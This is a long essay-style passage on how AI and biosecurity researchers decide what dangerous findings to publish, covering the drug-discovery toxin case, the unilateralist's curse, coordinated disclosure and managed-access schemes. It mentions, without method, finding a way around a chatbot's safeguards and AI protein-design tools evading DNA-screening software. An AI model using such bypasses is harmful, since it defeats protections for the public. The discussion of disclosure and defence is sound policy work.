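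## What falls on individual researchers, and can they carry it?

In the summer of 2019, Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and two students at Brown University decided to publish theirs. No conference or government had to approve either choice. AI researchers outside the big companies often have this freedom, because peer review comes late and arXiv doesn't screen papers for misuse.

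Suppose a doctoral student thinks of a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a language model that anyone can download. The student has to decide whether to develop the idea. If it works, they have to decide what to leave out of the paper, when to post it, and whether to warn the model's developer or other developers with similar models.

The student has reason to think about misuse early, because they can drop an untested idea without anyone noticing but can't recall code that people have downloaded. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that assessing risk at the start of a project might threaten openness less than restricting the results. They admit that this is hard in AI, where much research develops general abilities with many possible uses. It may be easier in narrower fields. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes early reviews of the risks and benefits of AI models trained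 on biological data, because the dangerous uses of these models are easier to name in advance.

### What one team decided

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone could misuse such software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never considered this. To prepare, they had their software look for toxic molecules. Overnight it listed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many apparently new compounds, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

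They had begun without much thought. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Ekins recalls that the idea came quickly, as they were running out of time before the conference. After seeing the results, he couldn't sleep and kept thinking they shouldn't have done it.

The researchers took the later decisions much more carefully. They considered deleting everything, but reasoned that other people could do the same and perhaps already had, so their colleagues needed a warning. They neither narrowed down the list by computer nor made any of the compounds. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that once they had demonstrated the threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further".

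They gave the talk and then wrote a commentary, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2022. It left out the list and the details of their approach, although the journal's reviewers could see those details. Ekins adds in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that convenes the conference, reviewed and approved the manuscript before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more details. Publication took five months. If the team had posted a preprint at submission, the details the journal cut would already have been public.

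Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. That same March, White House officials asked for a copy. Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. He told Radiolab that the list would be like "a red flag to a bull" for chemists, and that he didn't want to be responsible if somebody made one of the molecules. The officials accepted his answer. Ekins, the head of a small drug company, got to decide whether the American government could have a list of possible chemical weapons only because he had it.

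Some experts thought the team had overreacted. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". She pointed out that designing a molecule on a computer is far from producing a weapon, and that scientists who tried to make known chemicals more harmful very often failed. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

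### Would a checklist have helped?

Crootof proposes ten factors for researchers to weigh before they publish. Nine are about the harm: its source, who might suffer it, its type, its size, its likelihood, when it might happen, how long it would last, whether anyone could limit it, and whether victims would learn of it and be able to seek redress. The tenth is the opportunity cost, or the benefits people would lose if the work stayed unpublished.

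In the drug-discovery case, several of these factors are the same whatever the team published. The victims would be people whom somebody poisoned, and the worst harm would be permanent. The table gives illustrative answers for the factors that differ between publishing a general warning and publishing the full list.

| Factor | A general warning | The list of molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Somebody repeats the exercise | Somebody makes a listed compound |
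| Likelihood | Very low without expert chemists | Low, but higher because the search is done |
| When it might happen | Later | Sooner |
| Possible response | Companies restrict who can use their software | Governments prepare for particular compounds |
| What victims would know | Little more than before | Their doctors might recognise the poison |
| Cost of not publishing | Colleagues stay unaware of the risk | Small, if defenders can get the list privately |

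The comparison supports the team's main choice to publish the warning and withhold the list. It gives less support to Ekins's refusal to share the list with anyone. Governments and doctors could have used it to prepare for chemical attacks, which is an argument for giving it confidentially to the people who defend against them. But some of those people could also have used it to develop weapons, so his refusal was defensible.

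Crootof's factors leave out whether others would make the discovery anyway, a question that mattered a lot to this team. Google's policy on releasing research, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, does list a technology's "uniqueness" among its main considerations.

Crootof also mentions DREAD scores, which some researchers recommend for designers of machine learning systems. The letters stand for damage, reliability, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Security engineers use these scores to rank threats, typically by rating each of the five factors out of ten and averaging the ratings.

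Suppose two people score the drug team's list. Both give it 10 for damage, 6 for the number of people affected and 8 for ease of discovery. One thinks a competent chemist could easily make a working weapon from it and gives it 8 for both reliability and ease of exploitation, for an average of 8. The other agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and gives it 2 for both, for an average of 5.6. They disagree about chemistry, and calculating a score doesn't resolve that disagreement.

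DREAD also rates a flaw as riskier if it is easy to discover. This makes sense when engineers are deciding which flaw to repair first, because attackers will soon find an obvious one. But when researchers are deciding whether to publish, ease of discovery should lower the concern, because publishing adds little to what attackers would easily find anyway.

Neither aid specifies how much risk is too much, but both are worth using because they prompt authors to ask questions that Ekins and Urbina hadn't asked when they started. Ekins now recommends assessing the benefits and risks before starting work, including whether anyone should do it at all.

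### The unilateralist's curse

Ekins could keep his own list private, but he couldn't stop another company from producing and publishing one. When several groups can each release the same dangerous result, the least worried group effectively decides whether it becomes public.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They assume that everyone involved is unbiased and wants what is best for the world, but that each person's estimate of the value of publishing has some random error. If publishing would do more harm than good, most of them will probably see that. But the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one will badly underestimate the harm and publish.

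If each of *N* independent groups would wrongly publish with probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 10%, that chance is 65% for ten groups and 88% for twenty. To reduce it to 10% for twenty groups, each group would have to make the mistake only about once in 190 times.

The fission papers of 1939 fit this pattern because most of the physicists Szilard approached were willing to delay publication, but Joliot's group was not. GPT-2 also fits if publishing the model was a mistake, which is doubtful. Leahy's decision to hold back stopped mattering as soon as the Brown students published.

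The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often know each other. Suppose all the groups follow one shared judgement half the time and decide separately the rest of the time. Each group still has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing.

| Number of groups | All decide separately | Shared judgement half the time | Always one shared judgement |
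|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that one group will publish what the others would withhold, but it doesn't make the judgement any better, and when it is wrong, every group makes the same mistake. If a whole field has never thought about a certain kind of misuse, the chance that any given group would publish may be closer to 90% than 10%. The drug-discovery researchers had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins without considering weapons, and they doubted that their colleagues had done any better.

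### What a cautious author can do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest option is for research groups to share their evidence with each other. They may then stop disagreeing, and one of them may know about a danger that the others have missed. But describing a dangerous result to other groups also spreads it, and an author may not know who else has found it.

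A group can also correct for the curse by itself, by asking how far it would trust its estimate if every other group had looked at the same result and decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which a result is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and each group's error is about as large as the real differences between results. A group on its own should publish whenever it expects any net benefit. If there are two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if there are four, at least one standard deviation. Nobody can measure the value of a paper that precisely, but the example suggests that authors should be noticeably more cautious even when only a few others could publish the same thing.

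The remaining option is to let somebody else decide. Researchers can follow an existing rule, hold a vote among the groups that have the result, or publish only if they think such a vote would favour it. They can still believe that the others are wrong; the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A vote protects against a single reckless group, but it corrects a shared bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Nearly all AI researchers need publications, so a vote among them could easily lean towards publishing.

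*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, rightly objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could avoid the curse without even communicating. But an author can do this only if they realise that other groups may have found the same result and kept quiet, and outsiders can't distinguish that silence from nobody having found the result.

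### When conformity silences the wrong people

The obvious objection is that many people who ignored their peers turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought nobody should. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, admits that the principle might also have required Galileo to obey the Church, and calls this embarrassing.

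Their best answer is that it matters who gets a vote. The American public had a large stake in the Pentagon Papers but no access to them. An AI company's customers are in the same position when an employee finds that a product is unsafe. They would want to know about the problem but don't know there is anything to vote on, while the colleagues who do know may own shares in the company. An employee who imagines a vote should therefore include the customers.

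Conformity also does harm where people are already too reluctant to speak. The 2013 version compares the principle to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other, a local improvement that makes things worse overall. An academic who wants to post a new attack method is probably under more pressure to publish than to keep quiet. An employee whose contract forbids criticism of the company is under more pressure to keep quiet, and deferring more would make the problem worse.

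The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block publication. Suppose five people must approve a useful safety paper and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If they decide independently, the paper has a 41% chance of never appearing. A researcher at DeepMind, who needs several approvals, may face this problem more often than the original one.

People can also use the curse as an excuse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people bring it up especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something, and argues that unilateral action is mostly good. That may well be true of science as a whole, where most discoveries are harmless and most mistakes can be corrected, but it is less persuasive for the few results that would immediately help an attacker.

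A sensible compromise is to apply the principle more strictly to methods than to warnings. An author who thinks a system is dangerous should feel fairly free to say so without their peers' agreement, because a false alarm usually does limited harm. They should seek agreement before releasing a working attack. Ekins and Urbina more or less did this. The rule isn't perfect, since even a bare warning can start a search for the method, but it would rarely stop a whistleblower like Ellsberg from speaking out.

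### What researchers think about review

A survey on AI governance in autumn 2019 drew responses from 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. A strong majority thought that machine learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. NeurIPS introduced impact statements in 2020, and they proved unpopular. Researchers are evidently more willing to support review in general than to do the paperwork for their own papers.

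The survey is now seven years old and predates ChatGPT, and more recent surveys have asked about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what AI researchers named as their single biggest worry. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, misuse in 10% and misinformation in 9%, while only 3% named a threat to human existence. So misuse is among the field's leading worries, but no single worry dominates.

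In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 70% of respondents believed that publishing rejected manuscripts under their authors' names could deter people from submitting AI-generated junk. Researchers seem to think their colleagues care about their reputations. This doesn't show whether they would accept the same publicity for a paper that reviewers considered dangerous, because such a paper can be very good science and its author may be proud of it.

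None of these figures shows how many researchers would delay their own work, which is what individual responsibility sometimes requires.

### Why it is hard to do alone

Authors rarely see how others use their work. Someone who makes face recognition slightly more accurate may never learn which police forces have adopted the method. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of health data that somebody later reuses in a way that stigmatises a group. The researchers who collected the data could hardly have prevented that by thinking harder about their paper.

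Many researchers say they lack the skills too. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, held a series of meetings on responsible publication. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) reports that some participants thought the consequences of research weren't their responsibility, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. It advises authors to discuss possible consequences in every paper, even if they can't foresee the indirect ones, because they will get better with practice. It also points out that papers on similar techniques share many of the same risks, so authors needn't start from nothing each time.

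Practice won't remove the harm to careers. Holding back a paper matters little to a professor with 200 publications, but a doctoral student with three loses a third of their record, perhaps just before applying for jobs. The student can't easily explain the gap to an employer without describing the work, and if another group then publishes the same result, the student also loses the credit. Szilard recognised this problem in 1940 when he suggested paying young physicists extra for their silence. AI has no equivalent arrangement.

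Junior researchers also have less say. A supervisor usually chooses the project, and a student who thinks it is dangerous may have to raise the concern with the person who will write their references. Employees of companies can refuse to work on something, but they need permission to publish a warning about it. The people who know an experiment in the most detail often have the most to lose by acting on what they know.

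### Does individual responsibility excuse institutions?

Authors know about their work before anyone else, they can act before it becomes public, and if they keep quiet, nobody can get the result from them. They therefore meet three of the four conditions for leverage without any new rules. The fourth, the ability to recognise the risk, is in doubt, though Partnership on AI calls researchers the leading experts on their own work. It adds that many steps of research fall outside institutions' policies, and that the policies depend on what researchers disclose. For example, a conference reviewer can't ask about a dangerous variant of a method if the authors never mention it.

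Critics reply that focusing on individual responsibility excuses institutions. Evans (2022), writing about the drug-discovery case, argues that better intentions and training are not enough, because most researchers lack the incentive, knowledge and resources to discuss the security implications of their work. Universities and funders reward productivity, which they measure in ways that ignore the research's effects on society. Evans blames a myth that science is separate from society and done by lone heroes. If a paper causes harm, this myth makes it easy to blame the author and change nothing else.

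This criticism is mostly right, but it doesn't remove the authors' responsibility. Impact Ethics argues that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility in different ways, and that none of them has full control. Partnership on AI likewise concludes that no one group can do the job alone. When responsibility is shared, everyone can wait for someone else to act, so it helps to specify who should do what.

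It seems fair to expect researchers to consider misuse before they start, to leave out details that mainly help attackers, and to warn anyone who can fix the problem. These steps take some time but don't usually end a career. It is much less fair to expect a student to predict the effects of a general method on society, or to withhold a major result for years without credit. A university or company that wants such sacrifices should provide expert advice and protect the people who make them.

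The drug-discovery team needed help from institutions. The Swiss laboratory first prompted Ekins and Urbina to think about misuse, and later checked what they had written, as did the journal's editor and reviewers. Evans objects that researchers shouldn't have to depend on a lucky invitation to a security conference, especially one that arrives after they have built the software.

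## What can the research community do where no institution can compel?

Researchers can agree in advance on what authors should disclose, whom they should warn, and who should safeguard details that are too dangerous to publish, so that they needn't rely on a lucky invitation like the one Ekins and Urbina received. These agreements are voluntary, but some have worked.

### Six recommendations

In May 2021 Partnership on AI published six recommendations on responsible publication, with two for each of three groups.

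| For whom | Recommendation | Comparable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report what a paper adds, its possible consequences and the computing it used | NeurIPS asks about societal impact, but leading companies disclose less about their models than they used to |
| Researchers | Discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project | Hard for outsiders to observe |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early | Some companies review work internally but rarely publish the details |
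| Research leaders | Commend people who identify risks | Hard for outsiders to observe |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences | NeurIPS can ask for a revision, or reject a paper, if it omits dual-use implications |
| Conferences and journals | Have a separate panel judge the risk itself | NeurIPS and ACL have ethics reviewers, who seldom cause a rejection |

Partnership on AI deserves little credit for the conference practices, since NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, about six weeks before Partnership on AI published its recommendations. There is little evidence of uptake elsewhere, partly because a laboratory that holds a seminar on misuse has little reason to announce it.

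Some of the advice is still better than what conferences do. Partnership on AI suggests that authors discuss what their own paper makes newly possible, at a length that matches how much it adds. Someone who makes face recognition slightly more accurate could cite an earlier discussion of surveillance, while someone with a major breakthrough would have to write a new one. This would have spared NeurIPS authors much of the "fiction" they complained about in 2020. Reporting how much computing power was used would also help others estimate who could afford to copy a model, and so how long withholding it might work.

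Partnership on AI also wants ordinary reviewers to judge only whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and a panel that includes experts from other fields to decide whether the paper is too risky. The panel would consider redaction, staged release or restricted code before rejection. Without this separation, authors would have a reason to hide the worst risks. ICLR authors had much the same incentive when they deleted a warning about AI escaping human control after a reviewer criticised it.

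Partnership on AI acknowledges that the recommendations have drawbacks. Reviewers are already overworked, researchers may treat the exercise as box-ticking, and a thorough discussion of misuse could give criminals ideas. Authors could reduce that last risk by showing the sensitive part of the discussion only to reviewers.

Anyone can follow this advice from the first day of a project, but nobody loses anything by ignoring it. Partnership on AI suggested a stronger incentive on its project page. A pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, would advise on difficult releases and perhaps certify the researchers who took their advice. A certificate would matter more if employers or conferences asked for one.

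### Telling the people who can fix it

Coordinated disclosure is a more specific option for researchers. The finder of a software flaw agrees on a plan with the software's maker, and publishes once the maker has repaired the flaw or a deadline has passed. If the finder needs help, a coordinator can handle the correspondence. The *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* from New Zealand's NCSC describes a government agency in this role.

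CI-ISAC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the Australian coordinator's default deadline for publishing a flaw at 60 to 90 days after it notifies the maker. The coordinator uses the shorter end of that range if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, could do so very easily, or could reach it over the public internet. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, because customers will eventually read about the flaw even if the maker ignores the report. It also assures the finder that the wait will end.

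Governments have encouraged vulnerability disclosure without requiring it of the people who find the vulnerabilities. In July 2026, security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued joint guidance on how software developers and online services should work with outside researchers (Sivesind, 2026, *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*).

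The practice has already worked for discoveries made with AI. An Anthropic researcher used the Mythos Preview model to find a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company notified HAWK's designers in June 2026 and NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. The right people to tell were obvious, and designers can change or abandon a proposed scheme far more easily than one that banks already use.

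But a new AI capability often has no equivalent of HAWK's designers. Partnership on AI uses the example of software that makes realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight, and no company can patch that. A researcher who discovers such a capability could tell people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be building one, and checking those claims takes work and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Even asking around for the right person to tell reveals that the capability exists.

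Many AI cases fall in between. If a student finds a way around the safeguards of a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, the company can often block the method for everyone. If the model's weights are public, the developer can strengthen the next version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. The student should probably still tell the developer, but waiting 90 days to publish may achieve very little.

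The finder may also have to tell several organisations at once. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) discusses software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences. These tools tend to share weaknesses, because the weaknesses come from new biological knowledge or from faults in the public databases the tools rely on. Warning only one maker would leave the others exposed, so a consortium founded in 2024, the SBRC, coordinates the response. AI developers could benefit from a similar arrangement, since a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others.

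### The cryptographers' review group

CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, launched in November 2026. It also advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected, and planning for the failure of a cryptographic system. Its website listed 21 members in late November, most of them professors in North America and Europe. Members serve in a personal capacity.

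The group appeared at a useful moment. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported its launch on 29 November, when people online were speculating that AI had broken encryption, though nobody had public evidence of a practical break. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the rumours included false claims about RSA, a widely used encryption method. A day later, Anthropic released its four lattice papers, three of which contained results that supported the security of lattice-based encryption.

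CIRG's assessment, published the same day, also recommended that organisations combine encryption schemes based on different mathematics and design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. This advice helps even people who never see the details of an attack.

The cryptographers have no power to demand a paper, though. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they were withholding other weaknesses, they described close consultation with the US government but didn't mention CIRG in their joint statement, which Anthropic published. Some members may know more than they can say, but the group can publicly assess a finding only if a laboratory or a government lets them see it.

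Independence may also become a problem if the group grows more important. Some members list affiliations with companies, including IBM Research and firms that work on cryptographic products. This expertise is scarce, so excluding everyone with a commercial interest would probably make the group worse. Publishing those interests alongside each assessment would be more sensible.

### Managed access

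The best-developed example of managed access comes from biology. Companies that make custom DNA for researchers use software to screen orders for dangerous material. In a project that began in late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins such as ricin that this software failed to flag. They did this part of the study entirely on computers.

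The researchers handled the discovery as a security flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with other organisations to test the weakness and develop patches. Four commercial DNA companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the research. The team waited to publish until screening companies had widely adopted the patches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of those altered proteins that were more likely to still work like the originals.

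The team still had to decide how much to publish, since their methods and data could help someone look for new gaps. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication to make the work reproducible, and others wanted restraint.

The solution was to publish the paper in *Science* and give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The data and code are divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software.

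The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk falls, and sets out how to pass the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for storage and running the programme. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before. The advisers in the H5N1 dispute wanted such a system in 2012 but didn't have one. Ekins might have found one useful too, since he had nobody he could safely give his list to.

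The tiers deny attackers a shortcut, but the protein-design tools were open source, so a skilled attacker could repeat much of the work without applying to IBBIS. The patches protect even against people who never apply, but they may not last. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, discusses the weaknesses of screening DNA by its sequence.

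Few AI researchers could copy this arrangement without help. Microsoft had the money for an endowment, and the team knew which companies needed to install the patch. A university group would have to find someone to vet applicants and host the data for years, and its members might get less credit from hiring committees for that than for a popular open-source tool.

### Grading biological data by risk

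Several proposals from 2026 would make managed access less dependent on a single generous sponsor. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers for the tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) defines five Biosecurity Data Levels for the data that developers use to train such tools.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
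|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
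| 4 | What makes particular variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

Level 0 data would stay completely open. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing saves lives then.

At the higher levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data and could take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse English health records, already works this way. For the most hazardous data, researchers couldn't take out the weights of models they had trained on it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy records that no legitimate user should need, so that opening one triggers an alert.

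There is some evidence that controlling training data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the people behind the proposal trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen, and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would evade immunity.

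This experiment also shows a weakness in the plan, because the extra training used existing sequences, which the rules for new data wouldn't cover. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to require rarer data, measurements that link a virus's sequence to what the virus does. They admit that several models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to revise the levels.

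How much data to restrict is an open question. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asks whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology. A narrow rule would be less burdensome and easier to defend, but a model might learn the same capabilities from data the rule doesn't cover.

Data levels would be hard to adapt to AI research in general because nobody can say which sentences on the internet a language model learns to write scams from, and most of them are ordinary. Biologists can at least argue about which viruses belong on a list.

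### Private agreements between laboratories

Laboratories could also agree to tell each other about dangerous findings before anyone publishes, as Szilard proposed for fission research in 1939. AI companies might use such an agreement to share a fix, or to learn that a rival already has the same result.

Partnership on AI describes an option it calls "evented release", in which researchers withhold a result until a specific event, such as another group getting close to publishing the same work. A laboratory can't do this well if it has to guess how close the other group is. If laboratories talked to each other, they wouldn't have to guess. Talking would also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the least worried laboratory would hear why the others were worried before it published.

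Some AI companies have already agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the agreement among its members in March 2025. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works, because the members share the information privately.

The joint statement of December 2026 is the most visible recent case of two rivals acting together. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the same policy on disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and both are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common cryptography. It isn't public how much of the mathematics they showed each other, if any.

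Sharing could easily go wrong, because a private warning from one company could prompt another to pursue the same work. OpenAI began its own search for proofs in September 2026 after hearing a rumour about somebody else's. The safest things to share are flaws and fixes. If two laboratories want to know whether they have found the same dangerous method, each could show its method to a neutral expert under a confidentiality agreement. The expert could tell them whether the methods match without revealing either one.

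### How much leverage they have

| Arrangement | Does the work reach it? | In time? | Can it recognise the risk? | What can refusal do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recommendations | If authors choose to follow them | Yes, from the start of a project | As well as the authors can | Nothing |
| Coordinated disclosure | If the finder reports the flaw | Before publication | Usually, since the maker can test the flaw | The maker can't stop the finder from publishing |
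| Cryptographers' review | If a laboratory shares its results | Two weeks ahead for the lattice papers | Yes | The group can only criticise in public |
| Managed access | If authors hand over the material | Before publication | Yes, where specialists review requests | Keeps files from an applicant who can't recreate them |
| Agreements between laboratories | From members only | Possibly before a paper exists | Usually | Members could stop sharing with a laboratory that breaks its word |

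Only managed access lets someone other than the authors withhold material from a reader, and the authors must hand it over first. Conferences and journals could give them a reason to do so. *Science* did this by accepting a paper even though readers can't freely download its most sensitive data. A conference that insisted on open data would have pushed the same authors to publish everything or submit elsewhere.

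### Shevlane's alternative

Shevlane doubts that voluntary changes to a scientific field can go far enough, particularly when it comes to artificial general intelligence. If researchers keep publishing methods one paper at a time, whoever first builds such a system will be only one paper ahead of everyone else with enough computing power. A careful laboratory would then have to hope that all the others were careful too.

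He therefore suggests moving research on new capabilities out of open science and into a regulated industry, more like those that develop chips or drugs. A company that found a better training method would keep it as a trade secret and build it into a product. Customers could use the resulting models cheaply and even train their own through an interface that hid the method. Governments would set safety standards and decide which capabilities companies could offer.

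Universities would study how AI models work and fail instead of trying to build stronger ones. Companies would give academics deep access to their models, including versions saved at different stages of training, and regulators could require this. Shevlane admits it may be hard to separate what academics need for safety research from the "secret sauce" that others could use to copy a model.

Shevlane offers this as something to consider and says he isn't confident about it. He joined DeepMind in April 2022, after completing the draft and around the time he finished the dissertation. He discloses that his employer has a commercial interest in the subject.

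By late 2026 the leading American companies had adopted much of this plan's secrecy but faced only some of its regulation, and academics had no general right to the access Shevlane described. Open-weight companies such as Z.ai don't fit the plan at all.

### Who gets the power, and who gets left out

The most serious objection to Shevlane's proposal is that it would give even more power to a few companies. Shevlane concedes that companies may not build AI safely and that governments may regulate them badly. He replies that his system would at least give somebody the ability to limit dangerous technology, and that using this ability well would then be a matter for public policy. That is a fair argument if regulation accompanies the secrecy, but without regulation, companies gain control and the public gets little in return.

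The voluntary arrangements concentrate power too, on a smaller scale. A committee at IBBIS decides which scientists may see certain data, and Anthropic chose the cryptographers who first read its lattice papers. Partnership on AI shares Crootof's worry that companies might use safety as a pretext for secrecy. Giving the decision to an outside body like IBBIS, which doesn't sell Microsoft's products, helps. Such bodies would help more if they published how many requests they refused and why, and let applicants appeal.

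Vetting also tends to favour people at well-known institutions. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which an independent researcher may not have. A small university may struggle to run a serious internal review, and researchers in poorer countries may find it harder to prove their good intentions to a committee abroad. Researchers in these positions do useful work. For example, the students and volunteers who replicated GPT-2 taught the field a lot about how soon others can reproduce a withheld model.

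Supporters of managed access reply that the alternative may be no access. Judd (2026), who proposes a shared federal system for biological data in the United States, argues that managed access "makes opening data safe". Agencies could then combine and share data they would otherwise have reason to keep apart. Public money could also pay for the computers inside a trusted research environment, which would help researchers who can't afford their own. But somebody has to provide that money, and training large models there might require a special computing cluster.

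Shevlane's plan would exclude more people, since academics and volunteers would have to stop building new capabilities altogether. Cheap access to models would make up for some of this, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to show that a company's whole approach is wrong and has a better one to try.

### Antitrust law

Competition law generally restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they sell. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to wait longer for them, and regulators might see the agreement as either a safety measure or a cartel.

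Sharing information about a specific flaw is much less risky. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could stay close to what the agencies described by exchanging technical details of flaws and fixes, leaving out prices and product plans, and deciding separately when to release their models. If they believed a joint delay was necessary, they could ask the government to approve it. That would be slower, but an agreement to hold back products affects too many people for the companies alone to approve it.

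### People who refuse

None of the voluntary arrangements binds anyone who stays out. Partnership on AI describes a company that delays a release to work on safeguards, while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. The rules in Shevlane's regulated industry would bind that competitor only if it were in the same country or in one with similar rules. CIRG's members may have influence with Anthropic, but none of them listed an affiliation in China.

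Compulsion matters less when an arrangement spreads a fix than when it keeps a secret. Someone who refuses to cooperate with IBBIS can still redesign a toxin, but a DNA company with the patched screening software may catch the order. A bank that has changed its encryption is safer from every attacker who relied on the old weakness, including those who never agreed to the arrangement. Secrecy is much more fragile, because a single laboratory can end it by publishing the method.
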